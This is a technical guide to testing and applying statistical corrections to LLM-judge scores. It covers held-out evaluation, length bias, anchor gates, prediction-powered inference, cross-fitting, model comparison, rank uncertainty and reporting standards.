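A correction can improve a judge's scores even when its coefficients measure bias poorly, and a plausible correction can make the scores worse. A held-out test shows whether a correction helps. The analyst fits the correction on some of the human-rated answers, applies it to the judge's scores for the others, and checks whether the corrected scores predict the human ratings better than the raw scores do.

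The ratings used to test a correction must measure what the correction is meant to estimate. Ordinary user votes can test a correction meant to bring the judge's scores closer to human ratings, but one meant to measure quality apart from presentation needs labels that ignore presentation, such as expert verdicts on the content.

### Setting up the test

All answers to the same prompt should go in the same part of the split. A random split of BigGen Bench would put answers to the same prompt in both parts, and the test would probably overstate how well the correction works on new prompts. If the correction is meant for models that nobody has rated yet, the test should also hold out every answer from some models.

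Three measures are useful. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the rating with the highest predicted probability was the actual rating. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of the actual rating, so lower is better. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

Suppose a judge gives every answer a 95% chance of satisfying people, but only 70% of the answers do. Half of the answers are long, and 95% of those satisfy people, compared with 45% of the short ones.

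| | Predicted probability | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 0.95 | 70% | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Recalibrated, no covariates | 0.70 | 70% | 0.61 | 0 |
| Recalibrated with length | 0.95 (long), 0.45 (short) | 75% | 0.44 | 0 |

Recalibration alone removes the judge's overconfidence, but every prediction stays above 50%, so accuracy doesn't change. Adding length to the correction reverses the verdict on short answers, which raises accuracy. The overall calibration error is zero for both corrections, but without length, the predictions are 25 points too low for long answers and 25 points too high for short ones. The calibration error is therefore worth computing separately for long and short answers.

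The recalibrated judge in this example does no better than a constant prediction of 70%, which needs no judge. This can also happen with real ratings. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared LLM judges with workers' ratings and found that a fitted constant had about as small an average error as the bias-corrected scores. The best cross-validated R² was 0.085, so the judges explained less than 9% of the variance in individual ratings. A held-out test should therefore compare the corrected judge with a fitted constant and with a model that uses the covariates but not the judge's score. If either does as well as the corrected judge, the judge's score is adding nothing.

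The test set has to be large enough to show a realistic improvement. Suppose the correction changes 10% of the verdicts and is right in 70% of those cases, a net gain of 4 percentage points. With 200 test labels, that is 14 changes for the better and 6 for the worse, which gives a p-value of 0.12. With 500 labels, it is 35 against 15, and the p-value is 0.007. Cross-entropy often shows a difference with fewer labels, because it also reflects changes in probability that don't reverse a verdict.

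### Recalibration does most of the work

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the Bridge model with few labels. They set aside 20% of each dataset, fitted the model on 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 human ratings from the rest, and repeated this with ten random splits. On BigGen Bench, no instruction appeared in both parts. They used no covariates in this test and averaged the results over six judges.

The fitted models consistently did better than the raw judges on accuracy, cross-entropy and calibration error. Bridge was never worse than a multinomial logistic regression on the judge's probabilities, and it was clearly better on BigGen Bench. Accuracy can improve even without covariates because these ratings have three or five levels. If a judge gives too many top ratings, moving the thresholds changes the most probable rating for some answers.

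When Maia Polo and colleagues added the covariates in a separate comparison, cross-entropy improved further on both datasets, but accuracy improved noticeably only on Chatbot Arena. Recalibration alone produced the largest gains. A small average gain can accompany large changes to individual predictions. With Selene-1-Mini as the judge, for example, the covariates substantially changed the predicted preference for some Arena pairs.

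Fitting covariates also requires more labels. Bridge would need 50 labels on BigGen Bench without covariates and 360 with all 31, by a common rule of thumb of ten labels per parameter.

The same trade-off applies to the shape of the recalibration curve, which can range from a straight line to an unrestricted function, as Subasic and colleagues note. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a linear correction with a flexible neural one. The linear version reproduced the distribution of human scores about twice as well with 100 labels, but the neural version was better on every measure with 1,500.

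*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) tested a more recent judge and found larger benefits from going beyond plain recalibration. The judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, and the test covered five datasets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons. The paper's method, CaLLM, searches for groups of comparisons in which the judge's stated confidence is systematically too high or too low, and corrects each group. It uses embeddings of the two answers to find these groups, so nobody has to name them in advance. The test used five-fold cross-validation, with all comparisons for the same prompt in the same fold.

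On average, CaLLM raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points over the raw judge and reduced cross-entropy by 24%. For every dataset and type of bias tested, it also had a lower calibration error within groups than methods that apply one recalibration to all comparisons. Adding an input that shows which answer was longer reduced the remaining length-related error by 32% on average.

Part of the gain in accuracy may come from the embeddings, which can predict human preferences without the judge when there are tens of thousands of labels. CaLLM also did better than AlpacaEval's length control, but that comparison favours CaLLM because length control uses no human labels and predicts the judge's verdict if the responses were equally long, rather than the verdict people would give.

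### Where a length correction helps and where it harms

In a July 2026 study of when a judge can be debiased, Xu and colleagues found that correcting for length helped on some datasets and hurt on others. The correction for LLMBar also included formatting.

| Dataset | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Neighbor (adversarial) | Agreement with human verdicts | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LLMBar, Manual (adversarial) | Agreement with human verdicts | 0.63 | 0.80 |
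| LLMBar, Natural | Agreement with human verdicts | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SummEval | Share of the best summaries found | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar | Share of the two best answers found | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The judge for LLMBar was GPT-4o-mini. Nectar has seven answers to each prompt, and its reference ranking comes from GPT-4, another LLM judge. GPT-4 itself rewards detail, which is partly why length counts as a sign of quality in Nectar. The SummEval result covers only 20 articles.

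On Neighbor, the corrected judge agreed with the human verdict 86% of the time, but always choosing the shorter answer would have agreed about 87% of the time, since the longer answer was better in only 13% of the pairs. The gain from the correction shows that length was misleading the judge, but not that the judge still contributed anything after the correction.

Xu and colleagues also corrected the datasets differently. For LLMBar, they fitted a logistic regression to the human verdicts, with five-fold cross-validation. For SummEval and Nectar, they used a correction without human labels, which must assume that quality is unrelated to length. A correction fitted to SummEval's human scores could have accounted for longer summaries tending to be better, and would probably have done less harm.

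Without labels, the correction does more harm the more closely the covariate tracks true quality. A short calculation, which is not in the paper by Xu and colleagues, shows where the harm begins to outweigh the benefit. Measure quality θ and the covariate x in standard deviations, let r be their correlation, and let the judge add c for each unit of x. With unlimited verdicts, the uncorrected score is θ + cx, and its correlation with true quality is

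(1 + cr) / √(1 + c² + 2cr)

The correction removes everything that rises and falls with x, including real quality. This leaves θ − rx, which has a correlation of √(1 − r²) with true quality. For c = 1, the results are:

| Correlation r between quality and covariate | Uncorrected score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

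The two are equal at

r = (√(1 + 8c²) − 1) / (4c)

which is 0.37 for c = 0.5, 0.50 for c = 1 and 0.63 for c = 3. A strong bias does more damage if it stays in the scores, so a correction can remove more real quality and still be worthwhile.

In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, the crossing point ranged from 0.22 to 0.60. It rose with the number of answers, from 0.22 with 15 answers to 0.52 with 60. They warn against using any of these values as a threshold for a new task. Calculating r also requires trusted labels, and an analyst who has them can more easily test the correction directly.

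### Results for fifteen judges

Xu and colleagues also ran their label-free correction on fifteen judges, using their pools of answers about the Moon. These conditions favour the correction, because they designed the pools so that elaboration is unrelated to quality. The table gives the share of the five best answers that each judge found.

| Judge | Pools | Share found before | Share found after |
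|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1–3 each | 1.00 | 1.00 |

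The first five judges gained between 0.20 and 0.32. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen are individually statistically significant, because the exact test that Xu and colleagues used can't give a p-value below 0.25 with three pools or 0.06 with five. The correction also helped on answers about Python and algorithms, where it raised Llama's share from 0.46 to 0.72.

Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly preferred terse answers and lost 0.07, though with only three pools this could be chance. DeepSeek-Coder was too weak a judge for any correction to help.

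The perfect scores are limited evidence about frontier judges. These models can easily tell true statements about the Moon from false ones, and a judge that already finds all five answers can't improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an estimated elaboration coefficient of 0.46, which made no difference here but could matter where the answers are closer in quality. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini-2.5-pro had only one pool each.

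Length residualisation, a much simpler method that regresses estimated quality on length and keeps the residuals, worked as well as the full model. For the five biased judges, both methods found 85% of the best answers on average, compared with 61% without correction. This is expected, because the full model's estimate of the bias is almost exactly the slope of such a regression. The full model's main advantages are that it accounts for position at the same time and measures uncertainty. Showing each pair in both orders and taking a majority vote left the share at 61%.

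### The anchor gate

An analyst with too few labels to fit a correction may still have enough to decide whether to use one. Xu and colleagues propose an anchor gate, which tests the corrected and uncorrected models on a small set of trusted comparisons, called anchors. The gate turns on the correction only if the corrected model matches the anchors at least as often as the uncorrected model does.

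They tested the gate on pools where elaboration was spurious and on pools where it was a legitimate sign of quality. For each pool, they drew 100 random sets of anchors.

| Anchors | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction turned on, spurious pools | 22% | 34% | 49% | 59% |
| Wrongly turned on, legitimate pools (of 6,000 decisions) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of best answers found, spurious pools | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

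Correcting every spurious pool would have given 0.85, compared with 0.61 for correcting none. Testing with forty anchors therefore achieved a little over 60% of the possible gain, while testing with five achieved only a quarter.

None of the 6,000 decisions was wrong, but the risk may not be zero. The decisions came from only 60 pools, and the 95% upper limit on the share of pools with a wrong decision is 1 − 0.025^(1/60), or 6%.

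These error rates are hard to reconcile with the rule as stated. If the two models disagree on 20% of pairs, a set of five anchors contains no disagreement 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The models then tie, and the rule applies the correction. Wrong decisions should be common with five anchors, but there were only two. Anyone using the rule should require the corrected model to win by a clear margin, and should check the published error rates before relying on them.

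The 40 anchors cost about $0.14 when a stronger model supplies them, ten times as much as the cheap judge's comparisons ($0.014). Spread over 100 pools of the same kind, they add about 10% to the cost. Xu and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o-mini with the gate is then 18 times cheaper than GPT-5.1, with a recall of 0.89 against 0.93. The 0.89 is optimistic because GPT-4o-mini achieved it with the correction always on and the best number of comparisons. With all comparisons, its recall was 0.76.

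Anchors from a stronger model also only show whether the correction brings the judge closer to that model, which may be biased toward elaboration too. Human anchors avoid this problem but take longer to collect. At two minutes each, 40 comparisons take 80 minutes.

Human anchors also contain errors, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these errors carry over into estimates of the judge's accuracy. Suppose 10% of the anchors are wrong at random. A judge that is right 80% of the time will appear right 74% of the time, and a corrected judge that is right 86% of the time will appear right 79% of the time. The improvement looks like 5 points instead of 6. Random errors make a useful correction harder to detect, while a shared preference for long answers could make the gate choose wrongly.

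### Judges released in 2026

A correction can become outdated when the judge changes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Swapping the two answers changed at most 6% of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o. A padding correction carried over from GPT-3.5 Turbo would have the wrong sign for the five newer judges, because it rewarded padding and they all penalised it. Emotional tone and invented citations still affected the newer judges' verdicts, so sentiment may now be a more useful covariate than length for some tasks.

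*Reliability without Validity* (2026) also found little verbosity bias. On MT-Bench, the bias was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, although the paper warns that other tasks or rubrics could give different results. Neither paper tests a correction, so CaLLM's result with Muse-Glimmer-30B is the closest thing to a replication on a recent judge.

Changing the prompt can alter the judge as much as changing the model can. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) found that telling judges to ignore citations and similar cues can suppress the bias but also make them declare ties between answers that differ in quality. A test of a new prompt should therefore report how often the judge declares a tie and how accurate it is on pairs with a clear winner.

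### Choosing a correction and keeping it up to date

The following procedure assumes that the target is human ratings:

1. Collect human ratings for the task and set aside a test set, split by prompt. Handle each criterion separately. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that corrections were robust to the choice of annotator only for criteria on which the human scores were stable.
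2. On the remaining ratings, fit a constant, a model with only the covariates, a recalibration of the judge, and a recalibration with covariates. Use cross-validation within these ratings to choose the covariates and any penalties, and use the test set only once at the end.
3. If the judge doesn't improve on the constant or on the covariates alone, use a different judge or prompt.
4. If recalibration doesn't lower cross-entropy, keep the raw scores. The raw scores are also enough if only the order of the answers matters and the covariates don't help, because an increasing recalibration function leaves the order unchanged.
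5. With fewer than about 100 labels, recalibration alone is usually the best choice. With a few hundred, try adding one or two covariates that are likely to matter, such as length.
6. Keep the covariates only if they lower cross-entropy on the test set and reduce the calibration error for both long and short answers. If the result is unclear, leave them out, because correcting a judge that has no bias can make its scores worse.

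When there are too few trusted labels to fit a correction, 40 or more anchors (items with trusted labels) can still show whether a label-free length correction is worth using. With no trusted labels, it is safer to report the raw scores as the main result, alongside the length-adjusted scores.

The test needs repeating whenever the judge, its prompt or the rating scale changes. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so it helps to run the judge on a fixed set of answers every month and compare its scores with the earlier ones. The test also needs repeating when new models are evaluated, especially if their answers are much longer or more heavily formatted than those used to fit the correction. A new kind of task is another reason to retest, since extra length can be padding in one task and useful detail in another.

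A retest can start with about 100 new human ratings. If the existing correction still has a lower cross-entropy than the raw judge and shows no clear error for long or short answers, the analyst can keep using it. Otherwise, the analyst should go back to the raw scores until there are enough new labels to refit the correction.

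## Estimating averages and rankings from corrected scores

A correction can make individual scores more accurate but their average less accurate. Suppose a judge scores half of a model's answers 0.2 too high and the other half 0.2 too low, and a correction leaves every score 0.1 too low. Each error is half as large, so the correction would pass a held-out test, but the model's average has gone from exactly right to 0.1 too low.

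If a judge is biased, scoring more answers only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. In experiments by Landesberg and Narayan, 95% intervals computed from raw judge scores contained the true average in none of 50 repetitions. Close agreement with people doesn't prevent errors either. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated significance tests on raw judge scores and found that, for many measures of agreement, false positives were most likely when judge and human agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when scores contain little random error.

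### Prediction-powered inference

A random sample of human ratings can repair the average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general method, which for averages is the same as the "difference estimator" from survey statistics. If f is the corrected score of an answer and Y is its human rating, then

estimate = mean of f over all answers + mean of (Y − f) over the labelled answers

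The difference Y − f is called the residual. Since the labelled answers are a random sample, the average f among them has the same expected value as the average f among all answers, so the two cancel in expectation and leave the average human rating. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the covariate model omits an important feature or gets the sign of the length effect wrong, although a poor model makes the interval wider.

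For example, suppose 10,000 answers have a mean corrected score of 0.70, and people rate a random 200 of them as satisfactory (1) or not (0). The residuals average −0.04, so the estimate is 0.66. With n labelled answers out of N, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the residuals / n + variance of f / N)

If the residual variance is 0.16, the first term is 0.0008. The second term is less than 0.00001 because N is large. The margin is 0.056, and the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.72. The human ratings have a variance of 0.224, so the 200 labels on their own would give a margin of 0.066. Reaching 0.056 without the judge would take about 280 labels, so the judge's 10,000 scores add as much precision as about 80 more human ratings.

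The mean residual of −0.04 has a standard error of 0.028, so it isn't significantly different from zero, but it still belongs in the estimate. An analyst who drops it whenever it is insignificant is again relying on the covariate model being correct, and the interval's coverage is no longer guaranteed.

The estimator targets the average of whatever ratings it is given. If those ratings are ordinary user votes, the residuals put the voters' own preference for length back into the average, even if the covariate model had removed it. Adding these residuals to a length-controlled win rate would therefore undo the length control.

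The labels also have to come from a random sample. If people rate only the answers that are difficult for the judge, the mean residual describes only those answers. Some answers can have a higher chance of selection than others, as long as the analyst knows each answer's chance and weights its residual by 1 divided by that chance. If difficult answers have a 10% chance and the others have a 1% chance, the weights are 10 and 100.

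### Cross-fitting

The cancellation also requires fitting the covariate model on different labels from those used to compute the residuals. A logistic regression with an intercept always has residuals that average zero on its own training data. If the analyst uses the same 200 labels for both steps, the repair term is zero regardless of the data. The residuals are also too small, which makes the interval too narrow.

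One solution is to fit the correction on other data. Cross-fitting avoids the need for a second set of labels:

1. Divide the labelled answers into five groups, and keep all answers to the same prompt together.
2. For each group, fit the correction on the other four and compute the group's residuals with that fit.
3. Apply the same fit to the unlabelled answers and average its predictions.
4. Add the group's mean residual to that average, and average the five results.

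Every label then helps both to fit the correction and to check it. Landesberg and Narayan vary this by scoring the full set of answers with one model fitted on all the labels, while still taking the residuals from the cross-fitted models.

The interval also has to include uncertainty in the fitted correction. In Landesberg and Narayan's tests, 95% intervals contained the truth only 15–52% of the time when their standard errors treated the fitted correction as known. Refitting the correction in each of 2,000 bootstrap samples and including the residual term raised this to 93–99%. Arawjo warns against ordinary bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, so the bootstrap is safer for large evaluations. Arawjo's software, evalstats, chooses a method by sample size and reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

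### How much the judge and the covariates add

If the corrected score is well calibrated and N is large, n labels are worth about

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between corrected scores and human ratings. In the example, ρ² is 1 − 0.16 / 0.224 = 0.29. A covariate that improves the prediction of human ratings lowers the residual variance and narrows the interval:

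| Residual variance | ρ² | Margin of error with 200 labels | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.062 | 223 |
| 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.056 | 278 |
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.048 | 367 |
| 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.040 | 541 |

Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. At 0.4, the judge makes the labels two-thirds more valuable.

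An uncorrected judge can make the interval wider than it would be with human labels alone. If a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and is right 70% of the time, its residuals have a variance of about 0.30, while the ratings have a variance of 0.224. The margin with 200 labels is then 0.076 instead of 0.066. The standard remedy is to multiply f by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. *Prediction-Powered Inference* uses λ = 1, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased.

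*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best choice of f is the expected human rating given the judge's score, or given the score and the covariates if the judge's errors depend on the covariates. Regressing human ratings on the score and covariates estimates this expectation, so a well-fitted covariate correction hardly needs the weight λ. The weight is mainly a safeguard for when the regression fits poorly or was fitted to other data.

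In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) took 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models and hid most of them. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a tuned λ, the remaining votes gave estimates as precise as 20–25% more votes would have given without a judge. Other judges gave gains of up to 35%. By the formula above, a gain of 25% corresponds to a ρ² of 0.2.

Chen and colleagues had less success with Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rivals. They used 10% of the votes as labels, or 41 to 49 per comparison. Across 1,000 random splits, 90% intervals from their best methods had close to the right coverage and an average width of 0.27 to 0.30. The usual formula gives a width of about 0.24 to 0.26 from those labels alone, so the judges don't seem to have helped. That is plausible because the judges were only slightly better than chance in half of the cases.

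Neither study used covariates. Landesberg and Narayan did, in a test of five systems with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5's ratings in place of human ones. Adding response length to the correction raised the share of correctly ordered pairs of systems from 91.8% to 94.4%. It also slightly raised the typical error of the averages, from 0.022 to 0.026, though both were far below the 0.083 of the raw scores. Since a covariate can improve the ranking without improving the averages, it is worth comparing the interval with and without each one.

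### Comparing two models

A correction fitted on several models' answers together can be right on average and still favour one of them. Suppose people label 100 answers from each of two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean corrected score | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Mean residual | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Estimate with the pooled residual of −0.04 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Estimate with the model's own residual | 0.64 | 0.68 |

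The pooled residual lowers both estimates by the same amount, so A stays ahead by 0.08. With separate residuals, B is ahead by 0.04. The covariate model can still use the labels from both A and B, but each needs its own mean residual.

B's lead is far from certain, because the difference has a margin of error of 0.11 when the residual variance is 0.16. Labeling both models' answers to the same prompts reduces this margin, because a hard prompt or a strict rater then affects both models in the same way. If the residuals of paired answers correlate at 0.5, the margin falls to 0.08.

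Labelling 200 answers from each of 20 models takes 4,000 human ratings, so it is tempting to measure the judge's errors once and reuse the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a method that allows this for yes-or-no verdicts. It uses the judge's sensitivity q₁ (the share of good answers it accepts) and specificity q₀ (the share of bad answers it rejects). If the judge accepts a share p of a model's answers, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the share that are good is

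(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.7 and p = 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. Lee and colleagues prefer this method to prediction-powered inference because it stays unbiased when the new model's share of good answers differs from that in the labelled data. Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this advantage. When good answers made up 30% or 70% of the labelled data but 51% of the test data, the estimates from Landesberg and Narayan's own method were off by 0.14, while the Rogan–Gladen estimates were off by less than 0.01.

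However, the method assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model, and length bias can make this assumption false. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of bad short answers, 50% of bad long ones, and 90% of good answers of any length. If half of the bad answers in the labelled data are long, the estimated specificity is 0.65. A new model writes only long answers, half of them good, so the judge accepts 70% of them. The formula then estimates the model's accuracy as (0.70 + 0.65 − 1) / 0.55 = 0.64, when it is actually 0.50. Lee and colleagues discuss letting the error rates depend on covariates such as length.

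Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case with real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was truly more accurate by 0.048. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of its lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
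| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to 0.528 |
| Prediction-powered with tuned λ, separate labels | 0.149 | 0.059 to 0.237 |

Sharing the error rates made the wrong answer look more certain. Youden's J, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Only the prediction-powered estimate had the right sign, but its interval also missed the true value. This may be partly chance, because with such a weak judge the estimate depends almost entirely on the labelled answers, and Fiedler split the questions into labelled and test sets only once.

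The division by J also explains why Lee and colleagues were more pessimistic than Boyeau and colleagues. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena gave more precise estimates than human labels alone. By their formula, a judge that is equally good at recognising good and bad answers must be right more than 85% of the time to improve on human labels alone. A tuned λ avoids this threshold because it gives a weak judge little weight. For comparing models, a tuned prediction-powered estimate with separate labels for each model is the better default. Rogan–Gladen is useful when the labelled data have an unrepresentative share of good answers and there is evidence that the judge's error rates are the same across models.

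Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing whether a model's mean residual is zero before reusing a correction, with 50 to 200 labels per model. A correction fitted on Llama 3.3 70B passed this test for a second run of the same model, a version with a different prompt and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a system designed to be unhelpful, whose scores were 0.31 too high. Smaller errors take more labels to detect. With a residual variance of 0.16, an 80% chance of detecting an error of 0.05 requires about 500 labels. A model that passes with 50 labels could easily have an error large enough to change its rank, so it is safer to add the mean residual even when a model passes, and to include the uncertainty in the interval.

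### Uncertainty in rank

Rankings usually come from a Bradley–Terry model, and the same correction works there. Boyeau and colleagues fit the models' strengths to the judge's verdicts on all comparisons, adding the human verdicts and subtracting the judge's on the labelled comparisons. They weight the judge's verdicts by λ. The resulting rankings were closer to the ranking from all 16,000 votes than those from the labelled votes alone. The judge's verdict can be a probability, so a covariate-corrected probability can be used directly.

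A single list of ranks hides how uncertain they are. A rank range is more informative. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus those that are clearly worse. Suppose a difference of more than 0.07 counts as clear:

| Model | Estimate | Rank range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | 1–2 |
| B | 0.66 | 1–3 |
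| C | 0.60 | 2–3 |
| D | 0.52 | 4 |

B is tied with both A and C, although A is clearly better than C. Such overlaps are common and don't indicate a mistake.

Twenty models already form 190 pairs, so the significance threshold should account for the number of comparisons, as with tests of many covariates. Boyeau and colleagues widen each model's interval with a Bonferroni correction and treat models with overlapping intervals as tied. This is cautious, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is significant. Arawjo's software computes adjusted intervals for the differences and groups tied models into bands. A range for one model's rank is enough to decide whether that model is in the top three, but a decision that depends on the order of several models needs ranges that are all correct at once (*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty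 Quantification*, 2026).

Rank ranges based only on a judge's verdicts can be narrow and wrong. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) compared 12 models and found that ranks based on strong judges' verdicts alone were less uncertain than ranks based on both judge and human verdicts. But the judges' most probable rank ranges differed from the reference ranking for 7 of the 12 models.

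### A new model unlike the fitted data

A covariate correction is least reliable for a model whose answers are unlike any in the labelled data. Suppose nearly all the labelled answers are within two standard deviations of the average length, and the correction adds 0.4 logits per standard deviation. A new model's answers are typically four standard deviations longer than average. A linear correction adds 1.6 logits, which raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.83. If the effect of length levels off after two standard deviations, the correction should add only 0.8 logits, which gives 0.69. The labelled data contain too few answers of that length to determine which figure is right.

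Isotonic regression is unreliable beyond the labelled range, because it gives every score there the same value as the nearest score inside it. Landesberg and Narayan flag a system if more than 5% of its judge scores fall outside that range. The covariates need the same check, since a very long answer can have an ordinary judge score. So do unusual combinations of covariates, such as long answers without formatting.

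The best remedy is to have people rate a random sample of the new model's answers. The mean residual then corrects the average even if the covariate model extrapolates badly. With 50 labels and a residual variance of 0.16, the margin of error is 0.11, which is often enough to detect a gross failure. Extrapolation may increase the residual variance, so the analyst should calculate it from the new model's labels instead of reusing the old value.

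Without such labels, Landesberg and Narayan recommend withholding the model's score and reporting only its rank. That worked for their unhelpful system, which remained far below the others after the correction. Fiedler's biology results show that ranks can also be wrong when models are closely matched, so reports should mark an unlabelled model's rank as provisional.

### What to report

According to Arawjo, only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. A reader of corrected scores needs to know at least the following:

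- **Target:** what the score estimates, who provided the human ratings, and whether each is one person's rating or a consensus.
- **Judge:** the exact model version, the date of access, the settings and the full prompt, as *LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends. *JudgeMoE* (2026) adds the score range, the rule for extracting a score from the judge's output, and whether expected scores came from token probabilities. In its experiments on combining judges, adding expected scores to plain ones raised the average rank correlation from 0.26 to 0.37.
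- **Correction:** the covariates and how they were standardised, the data used for fitting, and whether the residuals came from cross-fitting.
- **Labels:** how many there are for each model, how the sample was drawn, and whether any models share them.
- **Results for each model:** the raw average, the corrected average, the mean residual and the final estimate with its interval. Fiedler also asks authors to state which sources of randomness the interval covers and, for yes-or-no judges, to give the sensitivity, specificity and J for each model.
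- **Ranking:** a rank range for each model, the adjustment for multiple comparisons, and a mark beside any model whose answers fall outside the fitted range.

The worked example would then read: "People would rate an estimated 66% of answers satisfactory (95% interval 60–72%). The average corrected score was 70%, and ratings of 200 randomly chosen answers lowered it by 4 points."
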